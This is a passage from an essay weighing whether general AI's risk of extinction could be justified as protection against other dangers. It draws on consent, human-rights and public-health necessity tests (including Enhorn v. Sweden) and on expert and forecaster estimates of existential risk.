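This shows that wealth has some weight, but it also changes the argument from a claim that humanity needs general AI for protection to a claim that everything AI would bring is worth the danger. We would then have to ask, for each benefit, whether a less risky alternative could provide it. Ordinary growth or tool AI might bring much of the wealth, and Bostrom himself accepts that medicine could advance a long way without general AI. The assessment must also include economic losses, and Häggström expects AI to wreak havoc in every part of the labour market even if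 nothing worse happens. Unlike a speed limit set too high, a mistake that kills everyone cannot be corrected afterwards.

### The surgeon and the taxi driver

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Häggström compares it to a family in a taxi whose driver offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge rather than wait. Nobody sane would agree to the jump, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car.

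Häggström was writing shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the driver stands for Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. He lists three differences between them:

- The passengers know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for AI.
- Both the possible gain and the possible loss are vastly greater with AI.
- The driver asks permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

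Häggström thinks these differences all mean that Altman should be even more cautious than the driver. He is right about permission, and probably about the odds, since few passengers would be more willing to jump if they didn't know how wide the gap was. The greater stakes don't clearly support him. If AI might prevent a nuclear war, both the possible gain and the possible loss are larger than in the taxi, and the balance between them could be better.

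The two analogies give opposite answers mainly because they differ on what happens if nothing is done. Bostrom's heart patient will die within months without surgery, while Häggström's family will be five minutes late without the jump. Bostrom and Häggström have each assumed an answer to the disputed question of whether inaction is deadly or safe.

The two cases are more alike if one of the taxi passengers is having a stroke. Jumping the bridge is then no longer absurd, but the family should still ask whether there is another bridge nearby or whether an ambulance could come to them. Likewise, the heart patient should ask about drugs and stents before agreeing to surgery.

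The surgery comparison has another weakness. Surgeons operate on one person at a time, but launching superintelligence would be more like giving everybody in the hospital the same new operation at once, including those with a sprained ankle. Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ. Other things equal, he thinks the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than comfortable and secure people, and that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for speed. Comfortable people may indeed be refusing a treatment that dying people want. But an ordinary surgeon never has to settle that conflict, because operating on one patient doesn't endanger the others.

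Bostrom's simplest model also leaves out the difference between one patient and many. In a footnote, he says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the share of humanity expected to die when superintelligence is launched. In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies is then equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. But while a patient may well accept a 10 per cent risk of death for her own cure, a hospital may not kill every tenth patient to cure the rest, unless perhaps all of them agreed beforehand.

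### Whose consent?

A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has agreed. This rule is demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that it lets one patient with no medical training overrule many expert physicians.

Bostrom's calculations concern people's interests, not what they have agreed to. Doctors sometimes reason this way when a patient cannot decide for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for making such decisions. Under "substituted judgment", the person deciding tries to reconstruct the patient's own view of her interests. The "best interests" standard allows a more generic view of what is good for people. Bostrom's method resembles the second standard, because he assumes that people want long and healthy lives and works out how they could live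 longest in good health. Unlike these patients, however, most people can be asked what they want.

Häggström doubts that people would accept the level of risk Bostrom's calculations suggest. He thinks the average person would find even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 too high a risk to take for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would probably think it absurd to be asked. Häggström calls it paternalism to say that these people are confused about what they really want. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

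When a commenter made a similar complaint online, Bostrom answered that the patient in his analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform that decision. He added that the outcome will probably come from processes that are less than fully legitimate anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the paper as analysis, but it does not help a company that wants to use the analogy to justify going ahead without asking.

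Strict informed consent would require everyone on Earth to agree, and Häggström does not ask for that. Giving each person a veto would forbid almost every project that affects many people, and would have prevented much of the technological progress that made the world richer. But he also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because it leaves people with no right to opt out.

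Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and the voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he goes much further and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Americans could elect a Congress that favours building superintelligence, but they are only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. No existing institution could put the question to everybody. Even a worldwide majority would not give individual consent, because the family on the hill could be outvoted by the rest of the town without having agreed.

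A supporter of AI might answer that nobody has voted to go without it either. If the majority decided to wait, some dying people would lose a chance they wanted to take. But a patient's right to refuse an operation is much stronger than her right to demand one, especially if it might kill other patients.

Consent also has to be informed, which includes being told about alternatives. A surgeon who gets a patient's signature without mentioning an equally good drug has not obtained proper consent. Similarly, we would learn little from a vote between superintelligence and no protection at all if voters could also have had arms control and better vaccines.

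### The right to life

International human rights law has its own version of the necessity test. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits the "arbitrary" deprivation of life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies this prohibition to AI. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, considers whether a killing was lawful, whether it was proportionate to its aim, and whether less harmful means were available. A police officer who shoots a gunman to save a hostage may meet all three requirements.

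Druzin and colleagues base their argument on proportionality. They accept that AI can serve legitimate aims, such as medical research and national defence, but argue that none of these could justify humanity losing control of the technology and dying out. Plainly, no such aim could justify extinction itself, but it doesn't follow that none could justify a risk of extinction. They apply the test to a scenario in which the catastrophe has already happened, while a government deciding today has only probabilities. If general AI would reduce the total risk of extinction, proportionality might count in favour of building it. The requirement to use less harmful means is a stronger objection, because it applies even if AI would make humanity safer than doing nothing.

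The prohibition also binds only states, but private companies do much of the work on AI. Under UN principles, businesses should respect human rights, but these principles impose no legal duty. Druzin and colleagues therefore turn to the state's positive duty to protect life, which covers dangers created by private companies and harm to people abroad.

Human rights bodies have set different thresholds for how certain a danger must be before this duty applies. In a 1998 policing case, the European Court of Human Rights looked for a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The Human Rights Committee's 2019 guidance is broader and covers "reasonably foreseeable threats". In a later case against Australia, the Committee considered the effects of rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, although it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. Druzin and colleagues argue for the broader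 approach, which they think obliges states to regulate AI even while experts disagree about the danger.

But a duty to protect life applies to other dangers too. The Committee's guidance also mentions life-threatening diseases, and the UN agency UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI against outbreaks. A supporter of general AI could argue that a government that bans it leaves its citizens exposed to the next pandemic. A government cannot determine from the right to life alone which danger is greater, but that right gives it a strong reason to look for protection against pandemics that does not create a new threat to everybody's life.

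### Comparing alternatives without an attacker

The requirement to compare alternatives applies even when no one has done wrong. The rescuer at the locked car and the surgeon must both meet it, though neither faces an attacker. Imposing a danger on people needs a justification, and protecting them is a poor one if a much safer option would protect them nearly as well.

The demand that harm be necessary is stronger when there is no attacker. A would-be murderer has lost some of her protection against harm, yet the man she attacks must still shut the door instead of hurting her if that would save him. It would be strange if she had a claim against needless harm but ordinary people who have threatened nobody did not.

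The defender's freedom to choose among several acceptable options is harder to apply to AI development. Like the bodyguard, an AI company mostly risks other people's lives, so Hurka's and McMahan's stricter rules suit it better than Lazar's. Unless those people consent, the company should not choose a plan that is merely better than doing nothing when a safer one is available.

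## What do public-health ethics and law mean by the least restrictive alternative?

The least restrictive alternative is the measure that achieves a public goal with the smallest burden on people's rights and interests. Public-health officials often have to restrict people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a man who has caught tuberculosis may infect others by going to work. If taking pills while a nurse watches would stop him from being infectious, officials should not lock him up.

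### Five conditions

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, set out five conditions that a health measure must meet before it may override values such as liberty, privacy or fairness. Suppose officials want to detain a tuberculosis patient who keeps abandoning his treatment, and that he could instead take it under supervision. The conditions would apply like this:

- Effectiveness: detaining him must be likely to protect other people. It probably would if he is still infectious.
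- Proportionality: the benefits must outweigh the harm. Preventing a dozen infections might justify taking away some months of one man's freedom.
- Necessity: officials must look for a less troubling way to reach the same goal. If he would finish the course under supervision, perhaps with a small payment each week, detention fails here.
- Least infringement: if they do have to detain him, they should keep it short and tell only those who need to know about his illness.
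- Public justification: they must explain their reasons to him and to the public.

Childress and colleagues require officials who favour force to believe in good faith that it is necessary and to have reasons for that belief, but don't usually require them to try the gentler measure first. The World Health Organization is stricter about patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis. It accepts compulsory isolation only after all voluntary measures have failed, according to *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*, a page from a human rights guide. This protects the patient better, but he may infect several people while officials try those measures. Aloyo's objection to last resort in war applies here too.

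Some of the ten people who wrote the framework thought "necessity" was too strong a word. They still wanted a condition of this kind, because effectiveness and proportionality alone would let officials detain anyone whose detention did more good than harm, even if a weekly payment would work just as well.

### One condition or two?

Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that the third and fourth conditions are the same. Childress and colleagues seem to mean that a measure is necessary if no equally effective alternative infringes people's rights and interests less, and such a measure is also the least infringing one.

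Officials have to compare particular measures, with all their drawbacks, instead of ranking kinds of measure in advance. This makes it hard to separate necessity from least infringement by using the first to choose the kind of measure and the second to choose its degree. A tax on sugary drinks, for example, seems milder than a ban, but Allen and Selgelid argue that a tax of a million per cent, which would raise the price of a drink to about $30,000, is in effect a ban. A tax can even be worse than a ban. They imagine a 20 per cent tax on large sugary drinks that applies only in the poorest areas and prevents as much obesity as a nationwide ban. The tax restricts choice less, but it is arguably more unjust.

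They use this reading to judge a dispute about bans on trans fats in food in several parts of the United States. David Resnik argued in 2010 that the bans might be unnecessary, because education and compulsory labelling might work equally well and restrict people less. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that Resnik had considered only liberty. They argued that people would probably die while governments waited to find out whether labels worked, and that he had not shown that these deaths mattered less than the freedom to eat trans fats. They also accused him of counting liberty twice, once when weighing drawbacks against benefits and again when looking for the least restrictive policy.

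Allen and Selgelid agree that Resnik should have considered more than liberty, but they reject the charge of double counting. A policy either passes or fails each condition, so liberty doesn't gain extra weight by appearing in several. Similarly, saying that a plant needs enough water but not so much that it drowns doesn't give water too much importance.

They also think that Wilson and Dawson misread the necessity condition by bringing in the deaths from waiting. The condition compares only measures that work equally well, so choosing between them causes no extra deaths. In their example, an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, while quarantine produces 20 at a cost of 10. Education produces more benefit per unit of cost, but quarantine produces twice the benefit, so the condition doesn't tell officials which to choose.

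This may be what Childress and colleagues meant, but the condition would then rarely rule out a policy, because real policies hardly ever work equally well. Under Lazar's rule for self-defence, quarantine just passes in the example, because it adds 10 units of benefit and 9 of burden. If it added 12 units of burden, it would fail. Wilson and Dawson's point about deaths also fits this comparison, since deaths count as a loss of protection. Allen and Selgelid would prefer to score policies by how well they meet each condition, so that a large gain in effectiveness could make up for a somewhat greater infringement.

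Finally, Allen and Selgelid apply the least infringement condition only where officials will use one measure for one specific goal. During an epidemic, quarantine slows the spread of the disease and extra medicine helps those who already have it. If officials could use only the least infringing way to protect public health, they would have to choose between the two, which would be absurd.

### Choosing the goal

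In *Ethical Frameworks in Public Health Decision-Making*, Grill and Dawson (2015) make a more basic objection to a later version of Childress's framework. They criticise it for treating health as the goal and values such as liberty as limits on how officials may pursue it. In their view, choosing the goal is as much an ethical decision as choosing the means.

When options differ in effectiveness, a "necessary" measure can be understood in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a measure is necessary if it improves the result at all. A strict curfew could then count as necessary because it would end an epidemic slightly sooner than voluntary vaccination. In the strong sense, a measure is necessary only if it is unavoidable, so officials would have to prefer voluntary quarantine even if it worked much less well.

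Setting a precise goal doesn't solve the problem, because whether a measure is necessary depends on which goal officials choose, and the framework provides no way to choose it. Suppose that quarantining 100,000 people gives a 0.8 chance of keeping further infections below 1,000, and that quarantining 500,000 gives a 0.9 chance. The larger quarantine is unnecessary if officials aim for a 0.8 chance, but it is the only one of the two that is enough if they aim for 0.9.

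Grill and Dawson want officials to list the options, rank them by everything that matters, and explain the ranking. This would also make officials more predictable. If an official detains 100 people for two weeks to save one life on average, and explains why she ranked that option first, the public learns roughly how she values liberty. If she says only that it was the least restrictive way to save a life, she might detain 10,000 people for two months next time and give the same reason.

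They are right that the choice of goal matters, as it did in the Gulf War, and it matters for AI too. Perhaps only superintelligence could remove every existential risk within fifty years, but there are many more candidates if the goal is to make humanity much safer.

But this is no reason to give up the necessity condition, because officials can compare the two quarantines without setting a target. They can ask whether raising the probability of success by 0.1 justifies confining another 400,000 people. Grill and Dawson also make a creative search for alternatives the first step of their own method, so they and the defenders of necessity would often do much the same analysis.

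### The legal tests

The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) explain when a state may limit the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They are non-binding guidance on the treaty. A "necessary" limit must rest on a ground that the treaty recognises, respond to a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. Under a separate principle, states may not use more restrictive means than the purpose requires. "Necessary" here is therefore closer to what philosophers call proportionate. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some rights, but only to deal with an actual or imminent danger, not merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger".

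American courts apply a test called strict scrutiny when a law restricts a fundamental liberty. As Childress and colleagues summarise it, the government must show that it has a "compelling interest", that its methods are strictly necessary, and that it has chosen the least restrictive alternative. Ordinary business regulation usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

Many European courts use a proportionality test with four steps:

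1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it would help to achieve that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would a less restrictive measure work equally well?
4. Do its benefits justify the burden it puts on people's rights?

Here "proportionality" names both the whole test and its last step. A measure that fails the third step is unlawful however large its benefits. If the milder measure works slightly less well, the stricter one can pass the third step, and the judges must consider the difference in effectiveness at the fourth.

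*Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), a European Court of Human Rights case, illustrates how judges compare alternatives. In 1994 Eie Enhorn learned that he had HIV and had infected a younger man. A medical officer ordered him to tell his sexual partners, use condoms, avoid heavy drinking and keep his medical appointments. He missed five appointments that autumn, and in February 1995 a Swedish court ordered his isolation in hospital for up to three months. The courts kept extending the order until it had lasted almost seven years. Because he repeatedly ran away, he was confined for about a year and a half of that time.

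The judges in Strasbourg accepted that HIV was dangerous to the public. They then considered whether detention was a last resort, meaning that the authorities had considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. Sweden answered that it had tried voluntary measures for five months before the first detention order. But it gave no example of a milder measure it had considered in the following seven years, and the court found that Sweden had violated Enhorn's right to liberty.

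The judges did not have to design a better plan for Enhorn or prove that one would have worked. They also expected the authorities to keep comparing detention with less restrictive measures. Detention loses its legal basis once it is no longer the last resort, so a comparison made in 1995 could not justify confining him in 1999.

The same court was much less demanding about compulsory vaccination in the Czech Republic. legalblog.ie's *Health*, a digest of the court's health cases, reports that the judges asked only whether the authorities had exceeded their wide discretion, and found that they had not. The judges did not ask whether the country could have adopted a less prescriptive policy, as some other European states had. Courts look harder for alternatives when a measure takes more away from people, and this surely explains part of the difference. Czech parents who refused faced a fine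 and the loss of a nursery place, while Sweden had locked a man up.

### Coercion made necessary by neglect

All these tests compare the options available when officials decide. Officials may have few options left because they wasted the earlier ones.

*Cause for coercion* (Smith, 2024) starts from Richard Coker's history of tuberculosis in New York. In the years before 1992, the city disregarded expert advice because it wanted to save money, and it failed to act as cases rose. Homelessness, overcrowding and HIV helped the disease spread. Health authorities then turned to detention and supervised treatment, which by that stage seemed necessary.

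Smith argues that such neglect shouldn't rule out coercion. Suppose a hospital could have controlled a virus with ventilation, vaccination and screening at the door, but did none of this, and can now protect its patients only by banning visitors. If the ban were forbidden, the patients would suffer for the managers' failure. If anything, a government that has put people in danger has a stronger duty to protect them.

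The philosopher Daniel Schwartz gives a reason to doubt that the ban is necessary. He thinks that if a woman deliberately destroys her own escape route and then has to kill her attacker, she violates the necessity condition, because she should have kept the harmless option open. But he doesn't conclude that she must let herself be killed. Smith similarly thinks that we may accept what a government does in the end and still hold it responsible for making that action unavoidable.

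In November 2025 Heather Hallett, chair of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, found in its *Module 2 Report* that by late March 2020 the UK's four governments reasonably believed that a first national lockdown was required and "had no choice", but that their own acts and omissions had put them in that position. If they had introduced the milder restrictions of 16 March earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter and might conceivably have been unnecessary. She also found that they had not examined closely enough what a lockdown would do to jobs, schooling and vulnerable people. This is a serious failure under any of these tests, because governments cannot tell which measure is least restrictive without working out what harm each would do.

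Other critics doubt that lockdowns met even the effectiveness condition. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry had refused to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Hallett reported evidence that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That estimate will not persuade anyone who doubts that the lockdown itself brought infections down. Scotland provides better evidence for milder measures, since swift local restrictions avoided a nationwide lockdown there in autumn 2020. They did not prevent another wave that winter, when a more transmissible variant arrived.

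Smith also thinks that people who oppose coercion should be the strongest supporters of measures that make it unnecessary. It would be odd to object to a ban on hospital visitors and also to masks, screening and better ventilation.

Similarly, if governments neglect vaccines and arms control for the next twenty years, general AI may then be the best protection left. On Smith's view, their neglect would not automatically make building it wrong. But those governments would be responsible for leaving humanity with such a dangerous choice, and today they can still invest in the alternatives. People who want general AI stopped have a reason to want better defences, and so do people who think humanity needs it because the world is badly defended.

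### Combining the alternatives to general AI

As with quarantine and medicine, the fair comparison is between general AI and the best combination of other measures. Defenders of general AI sometimes dismiss each alternative because it deals with only one danger, but vaccines against viruses can be used alongside arms control treaties to prevent nuclear war.

Suppose, as before, that general AI would remove a baseline risk of 20 percentage points but add 10 of its own. Pandemics account for 10 of the baseline points, nuclear war for 8 and everything else for 2. Biodefence could remove 7 of the pandemic points, and arms control could remove 5 of the nuclear points. These numbers are invented, and adding them up ignores small overlaps.

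| Plan | Risk remaining (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 |
| Arms control only | 15 |
| Biodefence only | 13 |
| General AI only | 10 |
| Biodefence and arms control | 8 |

General AI is better than either alternative alone but worse than the two together.

A defender of AI could answer that if measures can be combined, people should build general AI as well. Allen and Selgelid's argument allows this if general AI adds a net benefit. But the better the other measures work, the less risk general AI can remove, while the risk it adds stays the same. With biodefence and arms control in place, only 8 points would be left for general AI to remove, and it would still add 10.

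The defender's better reply is that general AI might deal with dangers nobody has foreseen, for which there can be no specific alternative. If "everything else" came to 6 points instead of 2, biodefence and arms control would leave 12, and general AI, if it removed those dangers too, would again leave 10. A fair comparison also has to include the money and political attention that each measure in a combination needs.

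### Restrictions on AI must pass the test too

A ban on general AI would also burden people, because it would limit what researchers may do and might deprive patients of treatments that AI would have discovered. Those who want a ban should therefore be able to explain why milder rules would fail.

At least one American state has made this a legal requirement. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), when state and local authorities restrict computer use in ways that infringe people's rights to property and free expression, the restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" and must serve an interest that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, offers similar text to legislators in other states.

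Governments have many milder options than a ban. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. A supporter of a ban could reasonably say that these are not enough, because an incident report is useful after a small accident but not after one that kills everybody, and a company can publish its safety plan and still take a large risk. But governments could also require licences, outside testing before release, or limits on how far a system may act on its own, and supporters of a ban have to address those options too. Any ban should also apply only to general AI, because preventing a superintelligence does not require outlawing software that reads X-rays.

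A rule described as mild can still amount to a ban. A licence that no company could ever obtain is a ban, and so is a tax of a million per cent.

Supporters of restrictions should not have to wait for weaker rules to fail. Childress and colleagues require only supportable reasons for a restriction in most cases, and Smith thinks it is too strict to require trying gentler measures first in a crisis if waiting could cause serious harm. With AI, trying a weaker rule that fails might result in catastrophe. The burden is also lighter than in Enhorn's case, because a company barred from building one kind of machine can build others, and a government can lift the ban if it proves to be a mistake.

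Montana's law applies the test only to governments. It doesn't require a company to show that its project is necessary, or that a safer kind of AI could not achieve the same goal. This is normal for a law that protects citizens from the state, but the ethical question also involves the rights of the people whom general AI might kill. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may not suspend the right to life even in an emergency.

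## How large are the other risks, and how much AI risk could they justify?

The earlier examples used invented percentages, but several groups have tried to estimate the real chance that nuclear war, a pandemic or AI will destroy humanity. They cannot count past cases, so their estimates are judgements and vary widely. For engineered pandemics, the highest estimate in the table below is more than 300 times the lowest.

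### The main estimates

The best-known figures are from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each danger within a hundred years. He warned that each guess "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* expresses doubt that anyone's estimates can be even that precise.

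The Forecasting Research Institute asked more people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts debated with 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar set out the results on AI alongside those on other dangers. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) covers pandemics, and *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) gives the nuclear experts' figure.

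| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
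| Other known human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 2% | – | – |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | – | – |
| All causes | about 17% | 1% | 6% |

The tournament figures are medians, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. For each separate danger, the experts were specialists in that field, and there were few of them. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on pandemics, so the 1 per cent in the table is the median of seven answers.

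In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord gave no new risk estimates, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. But he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst path scientists had considered and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the expected expiry in 2026 of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. For example, scientists had developed covid vaccines within a year, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

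Most newer surveys are about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers AI experts' views on catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk.

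| Who answered | When | Disaster | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None | 5% (median) |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| The same experts | May–June 2026 | A catastrophe of that size from any cause | 2100 | 15% if AI progress is rapid (median) |
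| 272 experts | Published June 2026 | Catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of AI risk |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 per cent versus 2.1 per cent), but less likely to cause extinction (0.074 per cent versus 0.38 per cent). Ord counted permanent collapse and inescapable tyranny as well as extinction, which should make his estimates higher than the tournament's. At the other extreme, a loss of $100 billion would be terrible, but it wouldn't come close to ending civilisation.

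An estimate of AI risk also depends on how likely people are to build powerful AI. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent, and among the AI experts from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The higher figures are the relevant ones for deciding whether to build AGI, because the lower ones allow for the possibility that nobody builds it.

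The estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a question much like the one put to AI researchers was about 50 per cent. The tournament's experts were not a random sample either. In the discussion below *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter quotes the institute's report as finding that about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Another commenter points out that wording mattered in a separate survey of the public, where people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that this would affect experts less, but nobody had tested it on them.

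### How weak the evidence is

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussion over four months did little to bring the estimates of experts and superforecasters closer together, although both groups were paid to be persuasive. In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

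We can't use past accuracy to decide whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions was unrelated to forecasters' views about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that depend on slow progress, but it is only weak evidence about whether a very capable AI would be dangerous.

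Mandel attributes the wide range of AI risk estimates to the lack of any close precedent from which to calculate a frequency. Data on present systems would not help much. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a tiny extinction risk, but the count would cover only present systems, not the future ones that might cause extinction.

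The largest risk estimates may also be biased upward. If somebody estimates twenty risks and makes a random error in each, the largest estimate will tend to be one with a large upward error. A blog post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), uses a simple model to argue that this effect could be huge. Its author warns that the article is not rigorous, and the size of the effect depends on how large the errors are. But the basic point is right, and it gives some reason to lower the estimates for AI and Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics.

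*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. That is a good reason not to treat the 3 per cent figure as a measurement. But it doesn't help the argument for building general AI to protect humanity, which needs estimates of both the AI risk and the baseline risk. If both estimates are worthless, nobody can know that the trade is a good one.

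The ratios between risks may be somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Mandel notes that superforecasters and specialists both rated extinction from AI as just over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, although the specialists' estimates were much higher. If every estimate were ten times too high, these ratios would stay the same. But the ratios also vary between sources, and Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war.

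### Aaronson's 2 per cent

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Aaronson calls the highest such risk a person would tolerate their "Faust parameter". He reasons that many other things threaten humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that much risk. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but says it would be far below the present risk, which he believes is well into double digits.

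Aaronson's limit covers AI development as a whole, so Häggström's warning against judging each model separately applies to it. For the total risk over 35 releases to stay within 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

A fixed limit on risk, even one set for the whole programme, leaves out how much danger AI would remove and how much of that danger vaccines and treaties could remove instead.

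### Working out the limit

Let *R* be the baseline risk over some period, *f* the share of it that an option removes, and *a* the new risk that the option adds. Humanity has to survive both the option itself and whatever baseline risk remains. If the two are independent, then:

Chance of survival = (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *f*)*R*)

If people do nothing, *a* and *f* are both zero and the chance of survival is 1 − *R*. So general AI is better than doing nothing only if:

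*a* < *fR* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*R*)

Now suppose that other means, such as biodefence and arms control, would remove a share *g* of the baseline risk and add a risk *b* of their own. General AI is better than these only if:

*a* < 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − (1 − *g*)*R*) / (1 − (1 − *f*)*R*)

When all the risks are small, this is roughly *a* < (*f* − *g*)*R* + *b*. The risk from general AI must be less than the extra danger it would remove compared with the other means, plus any risk those means would create.

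As an invented example, suppose the baseline risk is 5 per cent and general AI would remove 80 per cent of it. Suppose also that other means would remove 50 per cent of the baseline risk but add a risk of 0.2 per cent, for example because a vaccine laboratory might leak a virus.

| Plan | Baseline risk left | Risk added | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 0% | 95.0% |
| General AI with a 2% risk | 1% | 2% | 97.0% |
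| Other means | 2.5% | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Other means, if they remove 70% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 98.3% |

General AI is better than doing nothing only if it adds a risk below about 4.0 per cent, and better than the other means only if it adds less than about 1.7 per cent. If those means could remove 70 per cent of the baseline risk, the second limit would fall to about 0.7 per cent. An AI risk of 2 per cent, the level Aaronson would accept, is therefore proportionate here but unnecessary.

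Doing both would hardly help, because general AI would remove 2 of the remaining 2.5 points and add 2 of its own.

For bystanders the limits would be stricter. A five-to-one ratio like McMahan's would cut the 4.0 per cent limit to about 0.8 per cent.

### Trying it with the real estimates

In the best case for AI, it would remove every other danger. Then *f* is 1, and the limit on AI risk, compared with doing nothing, is the baseline risk. So we can first ask whether the people who made these estimates thought AI was less dangerous than everything else combined.

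| Estimates | Disaster | Everything except AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | about 9% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | about 0.6% | 1%, given AGI by 2070 |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | about 3% | 6%, given AGI by 2070 |
| AI experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | about 5% | 10%, given rapid progress |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | about 7% | 2.1% |

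The third column is rough. For Ord, it is the sum of his separate estimates, and for the others it is the median for all causes minus the median for AI, although subtracting medians is not strictly valid.

In the first four rows, AI adds more risk than it could remove, so building it would be worse than doing nothing. Ord's two figures are too close to show whether the same is true, given how uncertain he says they are. But his 10 per cent accounts for the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI this century, so the risk from building it should be higher.

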